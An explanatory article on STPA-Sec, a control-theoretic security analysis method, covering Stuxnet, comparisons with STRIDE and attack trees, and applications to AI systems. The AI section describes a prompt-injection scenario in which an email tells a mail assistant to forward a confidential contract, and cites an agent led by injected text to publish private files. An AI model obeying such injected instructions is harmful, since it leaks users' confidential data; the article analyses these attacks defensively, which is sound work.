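# STPA-Sec: security analysis as a control problem, and its use on AI systems

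## The argument and the method of 2013–14

STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for analysing the security of engineered systems, such as aircraft and power stations, together with the people and organisations that run them. William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented it at a computer security conference in December 2013. Analysts first identify the outcomes that the system's owners will not accept, then work back to the commands that could cause them. They consider how an attacker might cause such a command only at the end, whereas much security analysis starts with what attackers could do to a system. The method extends STPA, a technique for preventing accidents that is based on a theory of why they happen.

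### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and the fragments injure someone. On this view, preventing any one event prevents those that follow, so safety engineers build parts that fail less often or put barriers between one failure and the next.

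The domino model does not account well for accidents in which every part works. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs signalled touchdown, but unfolding the legs also made the sensors give a false signal. The software's requirements did not mention this, and the program cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another of Leveson and Thomas's cases, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft lock that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars rode on the local ferries, the lock disabled them, which brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

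Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes losses to inadequate control. Its basic unit is the feedback loop of control engineering. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to the thing it controls and receives feedback about that thing's state. The feedback updates the controller's process model, which is its representation of that state. In a human operator this is a mental model, and in a program it is a set of stored variables. Commands depend on the process model, so a controller that works perfectly will still issue a bad command if the model is wrong. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), the model may be flawed from the start, or the feedback may be incorrect, missing or late.

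Leveson's main illustration is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor added heat when it was already too hot. They thought it was starting up too slowly, they had no reading of how fast the temperature was climbing, and everyone at the plant believed that the liquid and the catalyst inside could not react together. The protective devices worked as designed until the reactor burst. The same analysis also applies to higher levels of control, where managers control operators and a regulator controls the company. At every level, the controller's job is to enforce constraints, which are limits on behaviour such as a maximum pressure. A loss follows when the interactions below the controller break a constraint.

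### Losses first, attackers last

Some years before STPA-Sec, Laracy's MIT thesis *A Systems-Theoretic Security Model for Large Scale, Complex Systems* (2007), which Leveson supervised, applied STAMP to the security of American air travel and to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The computer system that screened passengers had flagged several of the hijackers before they boarded, but a flag led only to a closer check of the passenger's luggage. The system gave nobody a specified way to keep a high-risk passenger off the aircraft. The design lacked a necessary command, and a search for broken barriers tends to miss this kind of gap because nothing has broken.

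Laracy called the extended method STAMP-Sec and gave it five steps. The first is to identify the threats, such as a terrorist taking over an aircraft, impersonating air traffic control or sabotaging a runway. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, moved threats from the start of the analysis to the end. They examined the structure that had let the system drift into a vulnerable state, which the threat then exploits, rather than treating the threat as the proximate cause of a loss. In February 2014 they restated the case in a short magazine article for computer scientists, using the military distinction between strategy and tactics.

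Young and Leveson use "tactics" to mean guarding a network against particular attackers. The analyst estimates who might attack, with what motives and skills, traces the likely path, and sets up barriers along it. When an attack succeeds, investigators identify the last barrier that should have stopped it. This applies the domino model to security, with the intruder's action as the first event in the chain. The approach depends on good intelligence about people who are trying to hide, and it leaves defenders with more threats than they can rank. Young and Leveson also reject some defenders' assumption that a defence against the most sophisticated attacker will stop the crude ones, since a simple mistake in requirements or procedures can let in an amateur whom nobody had considered.

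Strategy begins with the system's purpose. A nuclear power station has to produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, and the list of ways it can fail to do so is short, whoever or whatever causes the failure. The analyst refines this list into longer ones, tracing each item back to one on the list above. The authors expect far fewer vulnerable states than threats, and expect that controlling one such state will block many threats at once, including those from insiders and unknown attackers.

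The counting argument holds at the top of the analysis but is weaker lower down, because each refinement lengthens the list, and a large system can have many commands that can each go wrong in many ways. Any labour the method saves has to come from skipping intrusions that cannot lead to a listed loss.

The argument about intent follows from the control loop. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft has usually mistaken it for an enemy. A fault may have kept the identifying signal from reaching the crew, or an adversary may have sent a false one. In both cases the crew's process model is wrong in the same way, and the crew gives the same command. An analyst can therefore leave intent aside when identifying which commands are dangerous and in which circumstances, and consider it when asking how the process model went wrong.

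*Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) builds this into its definition of safety as freedom from losses. The system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, such as a death, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. Because the definition leaves out causes, safety includes security. Leveson grants that people can define the words as they like, but defends the broad definition as useful because narrow ones exclude common solutions. That is a fair reason for two professions to share one analysis, but it doesn't show that an analysis built for accidents will find the attacks that matter.

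### The steps

*STPA Exercise*, a set of teaching slides by Thomas, works through the whole procedure on a vehicle barrier at a guarded entrance. The analyst first lists four losses, which cover safety, security and basic function together: people are harmed, a vehicle or the barrier is damaged, someone gets in without authorisation, and someone with authorisation cannot get in.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which a security analyst would call vulnerable states. These are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. In the barrier example, the hazards are that the barrier damages an authorised vehicle, fails to stop an unauthorised one, or keeps an authorised one out. A hazard is always a state of the system, not of its surroundings. In aviation, flying too close to a mountain is a hazard but the mountain itself is not, because designers can influence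 the distance.

The analyst then draws the control structure. A human operator checks vehicles and sends Open and Close commands to a computer, which operates the hydraulics that move the barrier. Next to each controller, the analyst lists its responsibilities and what its process model must contain, in this case the positions of the barrier and the vehicles.

The analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could lead to a hazard. STPA recognises four ways, and the computer's Close command, which raises the barrier, can go wrong in all of them:

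| Type of unsafe control action | Example from Thomas | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The computer does not close the barrier although the operator has ordered it and no vehicle is present | An unauthorised vehicle gets through |
| Given | The computer closes the barrier while an authorised vehicle is on it | The barrier damages the vehicle |
| Mistimed | The computer closes the barrier too late to stop a following vehicle | An unauthorised vehicle gets through |
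| Held too long or too short | The computer keeps applying Close after the barrier is already up | The barrier causes damage |

Every entry names a controller, a command, whether the controller gave or withheld it, and a context. The context matters most, because whether the Close command is safe depends on where the vehicle is. Each entry can also be restated as a constraint. "The operator does not open the barrier for an authorised vehicle" becomes "the operator must open the barrier once a vehicle has authorisation", which the designers must then find a way to enforce.

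The loss scenarios come last and explain how an unsafe control action could arise. For example, the computer might ignore an order to close because its process model shows the previous vehicle still on the barrier, based on a report from the sensor in the road. The sensor may have failed, its response may lag, or someone may have attacked it remotely. A separate set of scenarios covers correct commands that are not carried out. For example, the operator orders the barrier closed, but it stays down because the power is off or the hydraulic oil is too cold.

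STPA-Sec differs from STPA only in the loss scenarios, where the security analyst adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. In a 2020 chapter, Leveson asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the feedback and other information in the control loop. Her example is an aircraft computer that fails to brake automatically after landing because its process model has the aircraft still in the air. Wheels skidding on a wet runway can cause that error, and so can an adversary who falsifies the wheel-speed signal. By 2026, Leveson was describing deliberate causes as part of ordinary STPA, which does not distinguish them from accidental ones.

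Thomas's slides depart from this account in one place. Under "additional security considerations", they add an adversary to the control structure as another source of Open and Close commands. The adversary has its own unsafe control action, opening the barrier for a vehicle without authorisation, and the proposed remedy is an emergency lockout command. This brings the attacker into the analysis two steps earlier than the official account allows, and the method's main example suggests why that can be necessary.

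### Stuxnet, as told and as it happened

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware that attacked the high-speed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Young and Leveson explained briefly in 2014 that the automated controller's information showed the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were, and the controller ordered an increase in speed when they were already at their maximum. In 2020 Leveson described the same example in the method's terms. The loss is damage to the centrifuges. The hazard is that they spin too fast, and the constraint is that they must never exceed a maximum rate. The unsafe control action is an Increase Speed command given at maximum speed. The loss scenario is that the controller's process model contains a speed lower than the actual one, which a software error could cause as easily as an attacker. Leveson's remedies, a mechanical limiter on the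 spin rate or an analogue speed gauge, would work in both cases.

The technical record differs. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the operation from the attack code and evidence about the plant's equipment, and found two separate attacks. The attack on rotor speed suspended the controller's legitimate code and ran its own sequence, rather than deceiving the controller. It raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, the malware slowed them to 120, almost a stop, and brought them back up. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an earlier analysis for the security company Symantec, likewise described the aim as reprogramming the plant's controllers and hiding the changes from the operators.

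The older attack, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, did deceive a controller. Its code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so the legitimate program kept running on false inputs while its outputs had no effect. According to Langner, the code probably also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the small controllers operating the relief valves read any pressure as normal and never opened them. This is a textbook case of a corrupted process model. The short account in effect describes the speed attack as using the pressure attack's mechanism. Langner calls the belief that the speed attack replayed recorded readings the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

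If the malware issued the commands itself, the loss and the unsafe state of an overspeeding rotor stay the same, but the loss scenario changes. The legitimate controller gives no command at all, so the analyst has to record either that a correct command (hold the speed steady) no longer reaches the drives or, as in Thomas's slides, that an adversary has become a controller. The choice of defence also changes. A more trustworthy speed sensor feeding the controller would not have helped, because the code that should read it was not running. A mechanical limiter would still have capped the speed, and a gauge with its own connection to the rotor could still have warned the staff.

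One level up, however, the human operators are deceived controllers. While the legitimate code was suspended, nothing updated the speed values in the centrifuge controller's memory, so any monitoring screen that read them would have shown the normal speed throughout. Langner could not establish whether such a screen was in use at Natanz. The operators' unsafe control action is failing to stop the centrifuges while the rotors are spinning outside their limits.

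Langner's account also reveals a weakness in Leveson's wording of the hazard. The slow-down run never exceeded a maximum speed. It endangered the rotors by taking them through their critical speeds, at which they vibrate and can break. The pressure attack did not need to change the speed at all, so a limiter on the spin rate would have stopped neither attack. An analyst who started from the loss and considered everything that can break a rotor could have written a broader hazard covering speed, pressure and resonance. The published version looks as though someone started from one attack and worked backwards, a habit the method is meant to correct.

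### Attackers who adapt

The standard objection to treating security as a branch of safety is that attackers, unlike accidental hazards such as a wet runway, study a system's defences and change their approach when a new one goes up. Laracy quotes the point from earlier writing on terrorism: if you plug one loophole, a determined adversary looks for another. Stuxnet's makers showed the same flexibility in 2009, when they switched from gas pressure to rotor speed and attacked a different controller to do it. A list of accidental causes stays roughly valid until the system or its surroundings change, but a list of deliberate ones can go out of date because someone has read it.

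Young and Leveson answer that their analysis does consider adversaries, but only after it has established which disruptions would lead to a serious loss, and that it supplements conventional security work. They also argue that the loophole problem results from the tactical approach, because there will always be another route that defenders have not blocked. In their view, a system that cannot enter the vulnerable state is protected even against routes nobody has thought of yet.

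This is a good answer when the constraint is enforced by something independent of everything the attacker can reach, such as a mechanical stop. It is weaker when the enforcement is another program on the same network, because that program becomes a target too. The analyst then has to add the new control to the control structure and repeat the analysis. Thomas does this for the barrier after assigning the computer to close it automatically, producing a new table of unsafe control actions for that function.

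The last step is the only one that deals specifically with hostile action, yet it gets the least guidance. To say how an adversary could falsify a signal, the analyst has to know about networks, access and the adversary's skills, none of which is in the control loop. Okamoto and Okano, two Japanese researchers who have written on extensions of STPA, point out that security analysis often needs detailed information about a system, and that one has to ask whether the control structure diagram contains enough of it. At Natanz, according to Langner, the early version of Stuxnet reached the controllers through the portable computers that engineers used to program them, or through an infected configuration file on a USB stick. An analyst diagramming the plant's normal operation would draw the operator, controller, drive and rotor, but would have no reason to include an engineer's laptop unless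 they counted "load a new program" among the commands. Without the laptop, the analyst would miss how the attack arrived.

Young and Leveson concede that no list of scenarios can be proved complete, because no mathematical model exists of a whole system and how people will operate it. They write that the analysis therefore depends partly on human judgement, which can miss things. They claim only that short lists and traceable refinements make the gaps easier for a reviewer to spot. Experiments would have to show whether reviewers do spot them, and whether they find more than they would by starting from attackers. In early 2014, Young and Leveson could cite case studies that were "showing promise" and a formal comparison with red teams due that spring.

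## Studies that set STPA-Sec beside threat modelling

Young and Leveson expected a comparison with red teams by spring 2014, but it does not seem to have been published. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) surveyed the method's uses and listed analyses of a gas turbine, a space system, a small drone, mining trucks and car software updates, but no comparison with a red team. Researchers have published comparisons done on paper, in which someone analyses a design with STPA-Sec and again with another method, then compares the findings.

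### Four other methods

STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft, is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying something one did), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst draws a data-flow diagram of the system's programs, data stores and outside users, and the data moving between them, then asks which of the six threats could occur at each point. Depending on the variant, the analyst examines each element separately or each interaction between two elements. In Thomas's vehicle barrier example, the analyst would ask whether someone could alter or block the signal from the road sensor to the computer.

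Threat modelling usually produces a long list of threats. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat modelling before proposing its own method, notes this "threat explosion" and the lack of a built-in ranking. In *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) reviewed twelve methods, not including STPA-Sec, and reported that STRIDE raises few false alarms but misses a fair number of real threats.

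To build an attack tree, the analyst writes one attacker goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, marking whether any one of them is enough or the attacker needs them all. For example, an attacker could get an unauthorised vehicle past the barrier by following an authorised one through or by taking over the computer, which might require both a network connection and a password. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, the tree's quality depends heavily on how much the analyst knows about security.

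CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from how people use the system. Analysts describe the normal uses, write "misuse cases" in which someone abuses the system, and draw the sequence of messages between its parts to find harmful scenarios. CHASSIS needs these descriptions, so it suits a later stage of design than STPA-Sec, which can begin once the system's purpose is clear.

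MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage of an attack. The techniques include poisoning a model's training data and prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model will follow as an instruction. The entries draw on real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. ATLAS gives an analyst a checklist of known attacks but no procedure for deciding which ones matter to a particular system. The comparisons below concern vehicles and do not use ATLAS.

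### Cars, mining trucks and a boat

In an MIT master's thesis, *A system theoretic approach to cybersecurity risks analysis of passenger autonomous vehicles*, Lee (2018) applied STPA-Sec and CHASSIS to over-the-air software updates for a self-driving ride service. Lee concluded that STPA-Sec identified additional hazards and produced more effective requirements, particularly where people, organisations and machines interact. CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle, and Lee suggested using it to supplement STPA-Sec. Lee then checked both analyses against a past vehicle hack and judged that the STPA-Sec recommendations would probably have reduced the risk.

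The back-test is a good idea because it uses an attack that came from neither method. But the hack had already happened, so the analyst may have had it in mind, and a single incident cannot show how many others the recommendations would miss. CHASSIS is also an odd choice for testing the argument of 2013–14. Yu et al. class it with STPA-Sec as a method that begins from the system rather than from threats, so Lee's result provides little evidence on whether to start with losses or with attackers.

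A second MIT thesis, Sidhu's *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (2019), came closer to that question. It studied a self-driving haul truck being loaded by a shovel with a human operator, and analysed one command, the "autonomous-stop" that the shovel operator sends to the truck. Sidhu made each unsafe or insecure version of the command the goal at the top of an attack tree, then used the tree to find loss scenarios. The combination of STPA-Sec and attack trees did better than any single method in SAE J3061, the car industry's cybersecurity guidebook, on process and on the quality and quantity of the threats found.

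The study compared a combination of methods with single methods, and it cannot show how much of the gain came from STPA-Sec and how much from the tree. It also covered only one command, which is a small part of a mine. Sidhu reported that the trees gave scenario writing the structure and traceability it had lacked in STPA, which may be the more useful finding.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, went looking for weaknesses. They had already analysed ReVolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous cargo ship, with STPA and STPA-Sec. Their six losses included collision, sinking and loss of information, and their four commands covered the boat's position, speed, course and access to its systems. They then added five modelling techniques to STPA-Sec, one at a time, and recorded the threats that each brought to light:

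| Technique added to STPA-Sec | Extra threats | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases | 2 | Data flow and encryption in communications |
| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the wifi network |
| Business process diagram | 1 | A malicious operator's keylogger stealing manoeuvring and cargo details |
| Model of social and technical dependencies | 0 | None |

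The paper concluded that the data-flow diagram was the best partner for STPA-Sec, partly because an analyst can convert a control structure into one almost box for box. The numbers are too small to rank the other techniques. They also depend on what counts as one threat, since a single rule to encrypt every link would deal with most of the five. The paper does not say how many threats STPA-Sec had found alone, and the same people were analysing the same boat again, so they might have found something new with any technique. Still, the study shows that STPA-Sec alone can miss threats. Analysts who had listed loss of information as unacceptable finished an STPA-Sec analysis without noticing that the boat's links needed encryption.

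Torkildson and colleagues also tested the order of work, which is central to Young and Leveson's proposal. They drew the control structure as usual, but looked for security threats before identifying unsafe control actions. This time they allowed the data-flow diagram to include components not directly involved in steering the boat, such as its 4G connection. They found four additional needs for encrypted communication, including on the links from the cameras to the controllers and from the remote control to the onboard computer. A breach of any of these communications could lead to an unsafe command, and they concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks.

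The experiment changed both the order and the diagram, so a richer diagram drawn at the end might have revealed the same links. The results list communications to protect, but they don't count the unsafe control actions under each order. They therefore support the paper's practical advice (model the data flows before STPA and again afterwards) better than its claim about order.

### Leaks that leave the controls working

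The missing encryption points to a general weakness in STPA-Sec. An eavesdropper can steal a secret without disturbing the system. The controller still has an accurate process model and gives the right command, and the machine carries it out, so a search for commands that go wrong can miss the theft. In an example from Yu et al., a tester sends requests to a car's electronics during a software update. STPA-Sec prompts the analyst to ask whether the car could accept an illegal request or drop a valid response, but not whether someone is reading the traffic.

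STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a second diagram showing the physical components behind the control loop, such as network devices and cables. Analysts mark which safety and security constraints each component could break, and examine most closely the components that could break many constraints or critical ones. This might have brought the engineers' laptops at Natanz into the analysis. In *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (2021), Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues object that the threats in STPA-SafeSec cover the integrity and availability of data but leave out confidentiality. Their own method uses STRIDE, which includes information disclosure as a threat category.

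Yu et al. replace the control structure with a model of the system as functions that process data, such as "encrypt", "transmit" and "validate". Their version, STPA-DFSec, still starts from losses. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it does not run, runs under bad conditions or takes too long. The analyst looks for causes in the function's own code, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the available computing power and the links between components.

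The comparison used a system that unlocks a car by smartphone, with the same losses and vulnerable states for the original STPA-Sec and the data-flow version. The original produced the scenario "the phone's software is modified maliciously", which the data-flow version split into three according to the faulty processing step: the phone skips encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, or runs an altered algorithm. One data-flow scenario could also correspond to several in the original, which identifies the affected activity, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same functions.

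Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) had earlier made a stronger claim in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, writing that their version found everything the original STPA-Sec did and more. Their example of an extra scenario was an attacker who ties up the processor until a time limit passes. But their analysis with the original method already included the late command and listed altered software and a slowed link among its causes. An analyst could have added a busy processor to that list.

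Analysts can also find leaks with the original method. The 2021 comparison used it to identify a case where registration succeeds but exposes the account name and password, with eavesdropping as one cause. However, the control loop does little to prompt such findings, and an analyst who has not listed "sensitive information leaks" among the vulnerable states may miss them.

### Help with inventing attacks

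The other common complaint is that the method gives little guidance on loss scenarios. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, attribute this to the method's origins in safety. They say it guides the analyst towards accidental causes but doesn't cover an attacker's aims, abilities or points of entry.

The simplest fix is a better list of prompts. In 2016 Schmittner, Ma and Puschner labelled the parts of the control loop with deliberate causes, such as a spoofed controller, a replayed command, a replaced sensor and intentional congestion of the feedback path. These prompts are easy to adopt, but they do not solve the problem with secrets. Torkildson and colleagues used this list in their STPA-Sec analysis of the boat and still missed the encryption threats.

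Altawairqi and Maarek propose a larger addition, an attack tree that also records defences. The top of the tree lists the attacker's intentions, without reference to the system. The middle shows how each intention could interfere with the controller, actuator, sensor or controlled process. The bottom lists the concrete exploits of particular components. They illustrate the approach with an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which intruders entered through a phishing email and left the staff unable to shut down a blast furnace. In their analysis, one unsafe control action is the computer opening the hot-air valve while the water pump is closed, and the tree is meant to explain how someone could cause this.

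They also attach a profile of the attacker's skills and motives to narrow the search. This brings back the guesswork about attackers that Young and Leveson wanted to avoid, but only after the analyst knows which commands are dangerous. Yun (2025), in *A Structured STPA-STRIDE Based Security Threat Modeling Framework*, makes a similar compromise for the control units in cars, combining STPA's control structure with STRIDE's categories. One of Yun's reasons is that STPA-Sec fits poorly with companies' existing security procedures.

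### Scoring without an answer key

In each of the comparisons above, one analyst or one small team ran both methods, so the second analysis could borrow from the first. Some of the analysts also had a stake in the result. Yu and colleagues were testing a method they had invented. They said in 2020 that running both analyses themselves might affect the validity of the outcome, and they planned experiments with separate groups. Stuart Madnick and Allen Moulton, who supervised both Lee and Sidhu, had co-written the STPA-Sec analysis of the gas turbine. Studies of this kind can show that a method is able to lead someone to a particular threat, but not how often it would do so for other people.

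They also had no agreed list of the threats actually present. Without one, an analyst who writes down more scenarios appears to do better, whether or not the extra ones are plausible, and nobody can tell how many threats both methods missed. Some research on STRIDE has used such a list. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes controlled experiments that measured precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct threats that participants reported. In one of them, teams that examined interactions did better than teams that examined elements one at a time. An expert has to draw up the list of correct threats, so the expert's oversights affect the scores, but every participant is judged against the same list.

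*Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk earlier, in two industrial case studies. Participants using either method found the same number of threats in the time allowed, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Counting threats alone can therefore mislead, so a trial of STPA-Sec should weigh threats by consequence and give each method the same amount of time.

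Even a well-scored list would not show whether the finished system suffers fewer losses. *Eliciting Cybersecurity Goals for Cyber-Physical System Conceptual Design* (Span, 2025) develops a related method that derives security goals from losses before engineers settle on an architecture. Span acknowledges lacking the long-term operating data that would prove an increase in security, and instead tries to refute the claim that setting goals early improves a design. Span reports that the claim survived two worked examples, a space traffic system and an off-road navigation system, as well as peer review and discussion among experts, though a false claim could also survive these tests.

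### Use by the US Air Force

The method has had more success with the Air Force, its first author's employer, than in experiments. Young later created Functional Mission Analysis for Cyber, a modified version of STPA-Sec for protecting military missions from disruption. According to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, an undated biography, the Air Force made it the standard form of mission analysis for its new Mission Defense Teams and required all its cyber professionals to learn it. According to a report by the Air Force's CyberWorx, the analysis and the teams were part of a wider reorganisation in which base communications squadrons that once ran information services and maintained hardware were to take on active cyber defence.

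An order to use a method is evidence that senior officers found it persuasive and teachable, but not that units using it withstand attacks better. An outside review also found problems with the teaching. In *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment*, Snyder, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied how Air Force wings, the large units that combine operations with their support, could keep working under cyber attack. They recommended that the training help students move from simple classroom examples to the complicated missions of a real wing, and that the Air Force's university supply good analyses of comparable missions as models. They also found that wings get little usable feedback on which protective measures work.

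## Case analyses of AI systems

### A mail assistant, as an illustration

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company gives its employees a large language model assistant that can read their mail and files and send messages for them. One loss the company will not accept is confidential information reaching someone who should not have it. The corresponding hazard is that an outgoing message contains confidential material and is addressed to someone the user has not approved.

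The control structure has four levels. At the top, the provider that runs the assistant sets its standing instructions and permissions, and receives logs of its actions. The user makes requests, approves actions and reads the replies. The assistant can issue commands to search the mail, open a file and send a message. At the bottom, the mail server and file store carry out those commands and return the text of messages and documents. The assistant's process model has to cover what the user wants, which files are confidential and who uses each address.

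In this loop, unlike the vehicle barrier's, feedback can act as a command, because a language model receives the user's requests and the contents of incoming mail as one stream of text. The sensor in the road can send the barrier's computer a false reading but not a command.

One unsafe control action is the assistant sending a confidential file to someone the user did not approve. An outsider could cause this with a prompt injection, by emailing the user a message that tells the assistant to forward the latest contract to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instruction, treats it as the user's wish and sends the contract. An innocent mistake could lead to the same control action. The user asks the assistant to send the contract to Anna, meaning a colleague, and it picks another Anna in the address book, who works for a supplier.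 In both cases, the assistant's process model is wrong about what the user wants.

One constraint blocks both: the assistant must not send a confidential file to anyone the user has not approved for that file. A separate program between the assistant and the mail server could enforce it. The program would hold any message containing a confidential file and check the address against a list that only the user can change, using a screen the assistant cannot operate. Neither the attacker nor the second Anna is on the list, so the program would hold the message until the user has seen the full address. It would not need to recognise the injection as an attack. Telling the assistant to be careful would be a weaker safeguard, because the same model would also read the injected text, which could override that instruction.

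The constraint still depends on the program correctly identifying confidential information. If the assistant copies three paragraphs of the contract into the body of a message, a program that checks only attachments will not block them. Users who see too many approval requests may also start approving them without reading them.

An analyst using STRIDE on the same assistant might list these threats:

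| STRIDE category | Threat to the assistant | Place in an STPA-Sec analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider writes in the name of the user's manager | A cause of the unsafe send |
| Tampering | Someone plants instructions in a shared file | A cause of the unsafe send |
| Repudiation | A user denies having approved a message, and no record settles it | Easy to miss unless the losses include such disputes |
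| Information disclosure | An intruder copies the provider's logs | Easy to miss, because no command goes wrong |
| Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the assistant's computing allowance | A cause of a message not being sent |
| Elevation of privilege | The text of an email gains the user's power to send files | A cause of the unsafe send |

STRIDE has no category for choosing the wrong Anna, because nobody attacked anything. An STPA-Sec analyst would find that mistake but could overlook the stolen logs, much as Torkildson and colleagues overlooked the missing encryption on their model boat. STRIDE's entries for spoofing and tampering would probably lead to a check on who wrote a text before the assistant reads it, while the control analysis would probably lead to a check on what the assistant sends, whatever it has read. A company would want both. An invented example cannot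 show which method would find more problems in a real product.

### Rules for an agent with tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns constraints of this kind into rules that a computer can check. It applies plain STPA to an agent, a language model that can plan and act through software tools. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. In the main example, the user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason.

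The analyzed case involves no attacker, but the paper also cites one on the code-sharing site GitHub in which injected instructions made an agent read private files and publish them. According to the paper, malicious input and model error both do harm because nothing limits how the agent combines its tools. This applies Young and Leveson's argument about intent to software agents.

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value timely news, so leaks of private information and late notices count as losses. The researchers then identify the behaviour that could cause each loss and write a requirement against it. Under these requirements, notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises sharing it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending when an event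 changes.

A program cannot enforce a rule about "private information" until someone defines the term. The first requirement therefore becomes a rule about data flow. Event details are private from people not attending the event, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. The second requirement becomes a rule about order, under which one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. A program outside the agent would intercept each use of a tool and then block it, require it, allow it or ask the user to confirm.

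The rules need labels on the data. The paper proposes adding them to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool would need labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output can be trusted. The program could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

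Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a logical model of the system written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible run up to a set length. The analyser quickly found runs in which private data leaked into an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants, so the rules are consistent and allow useful work. The test used no language model or working interception program, and Doshi and colleagues left measurements of coverage, usefulness and tiresome confirmation requests for later.

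The guarantee also assumes correct labels. If a calendar tool labels the medical appointment "public", the rule will let it through. According to the paper, companies should be able to trust labels on their own tools, but other tools would need certification or trusted vendors. The proposal is also limited to agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. An assistant with access to all of a user's mail and files is closer to the general-purpose kind.

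The paper is weaker evidence for STPA than for the rules. Its shortened procedure derives requirements from losses without a table of unsafe control actions, and a developer who had read about the GitHub leak might have written the same privacy rule without the procedure.

### Medicine, pictures and hiking trails

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested more broadly whether the procedure suits AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, they applied plain STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin case, they met monthly with two researchers over eight months, and for the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop. They concluded that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to AI, but that analysts have to adapt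 them to opaque models, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs.

Case studies like these can show that analysts are able to complete the steps on an AI system, and which hazards and safeguards they identify. Showing that the analysts would otherwise have missed those hazards would require a comparison with another method.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to help apply a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups and 145 losses, from which they derived 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. Merging duplicates under human supervision reduced the list to 50 hazards, and they designed safeguards for three of them.

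Young and Leveson had said that starting from losses would keep the list short, but here the list of losses covered every inconvenience to every group and grew almost as unwieldy as a list of threats. Some entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features rather than dangerous states. But the analysis also found that the app might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions, a hazard the authors say they would not have anticipated. Language models remove much of the labour of making the list, but people still have to decide which entries matter.

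### A data centre for AI models

Young himself has applied the approach to AI with Steve Comer, a security specialist at RAND, an American research institute. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk given in March, set out to protect an AI data centre from a nation-state attacker. The slides call the method STPA but take their security strategy from Young and Leveson. Naming the attacker at the outset seems at odds with a method that leaves attackers until last. In this case it probably serves to set how strong the protection must be, since the design decisions concern the data centre's purpose and operation:

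| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Must the centre always be available? | No, users can accept delays and interruptions |
| What software and connections does it need? | Fixed software and no networking |
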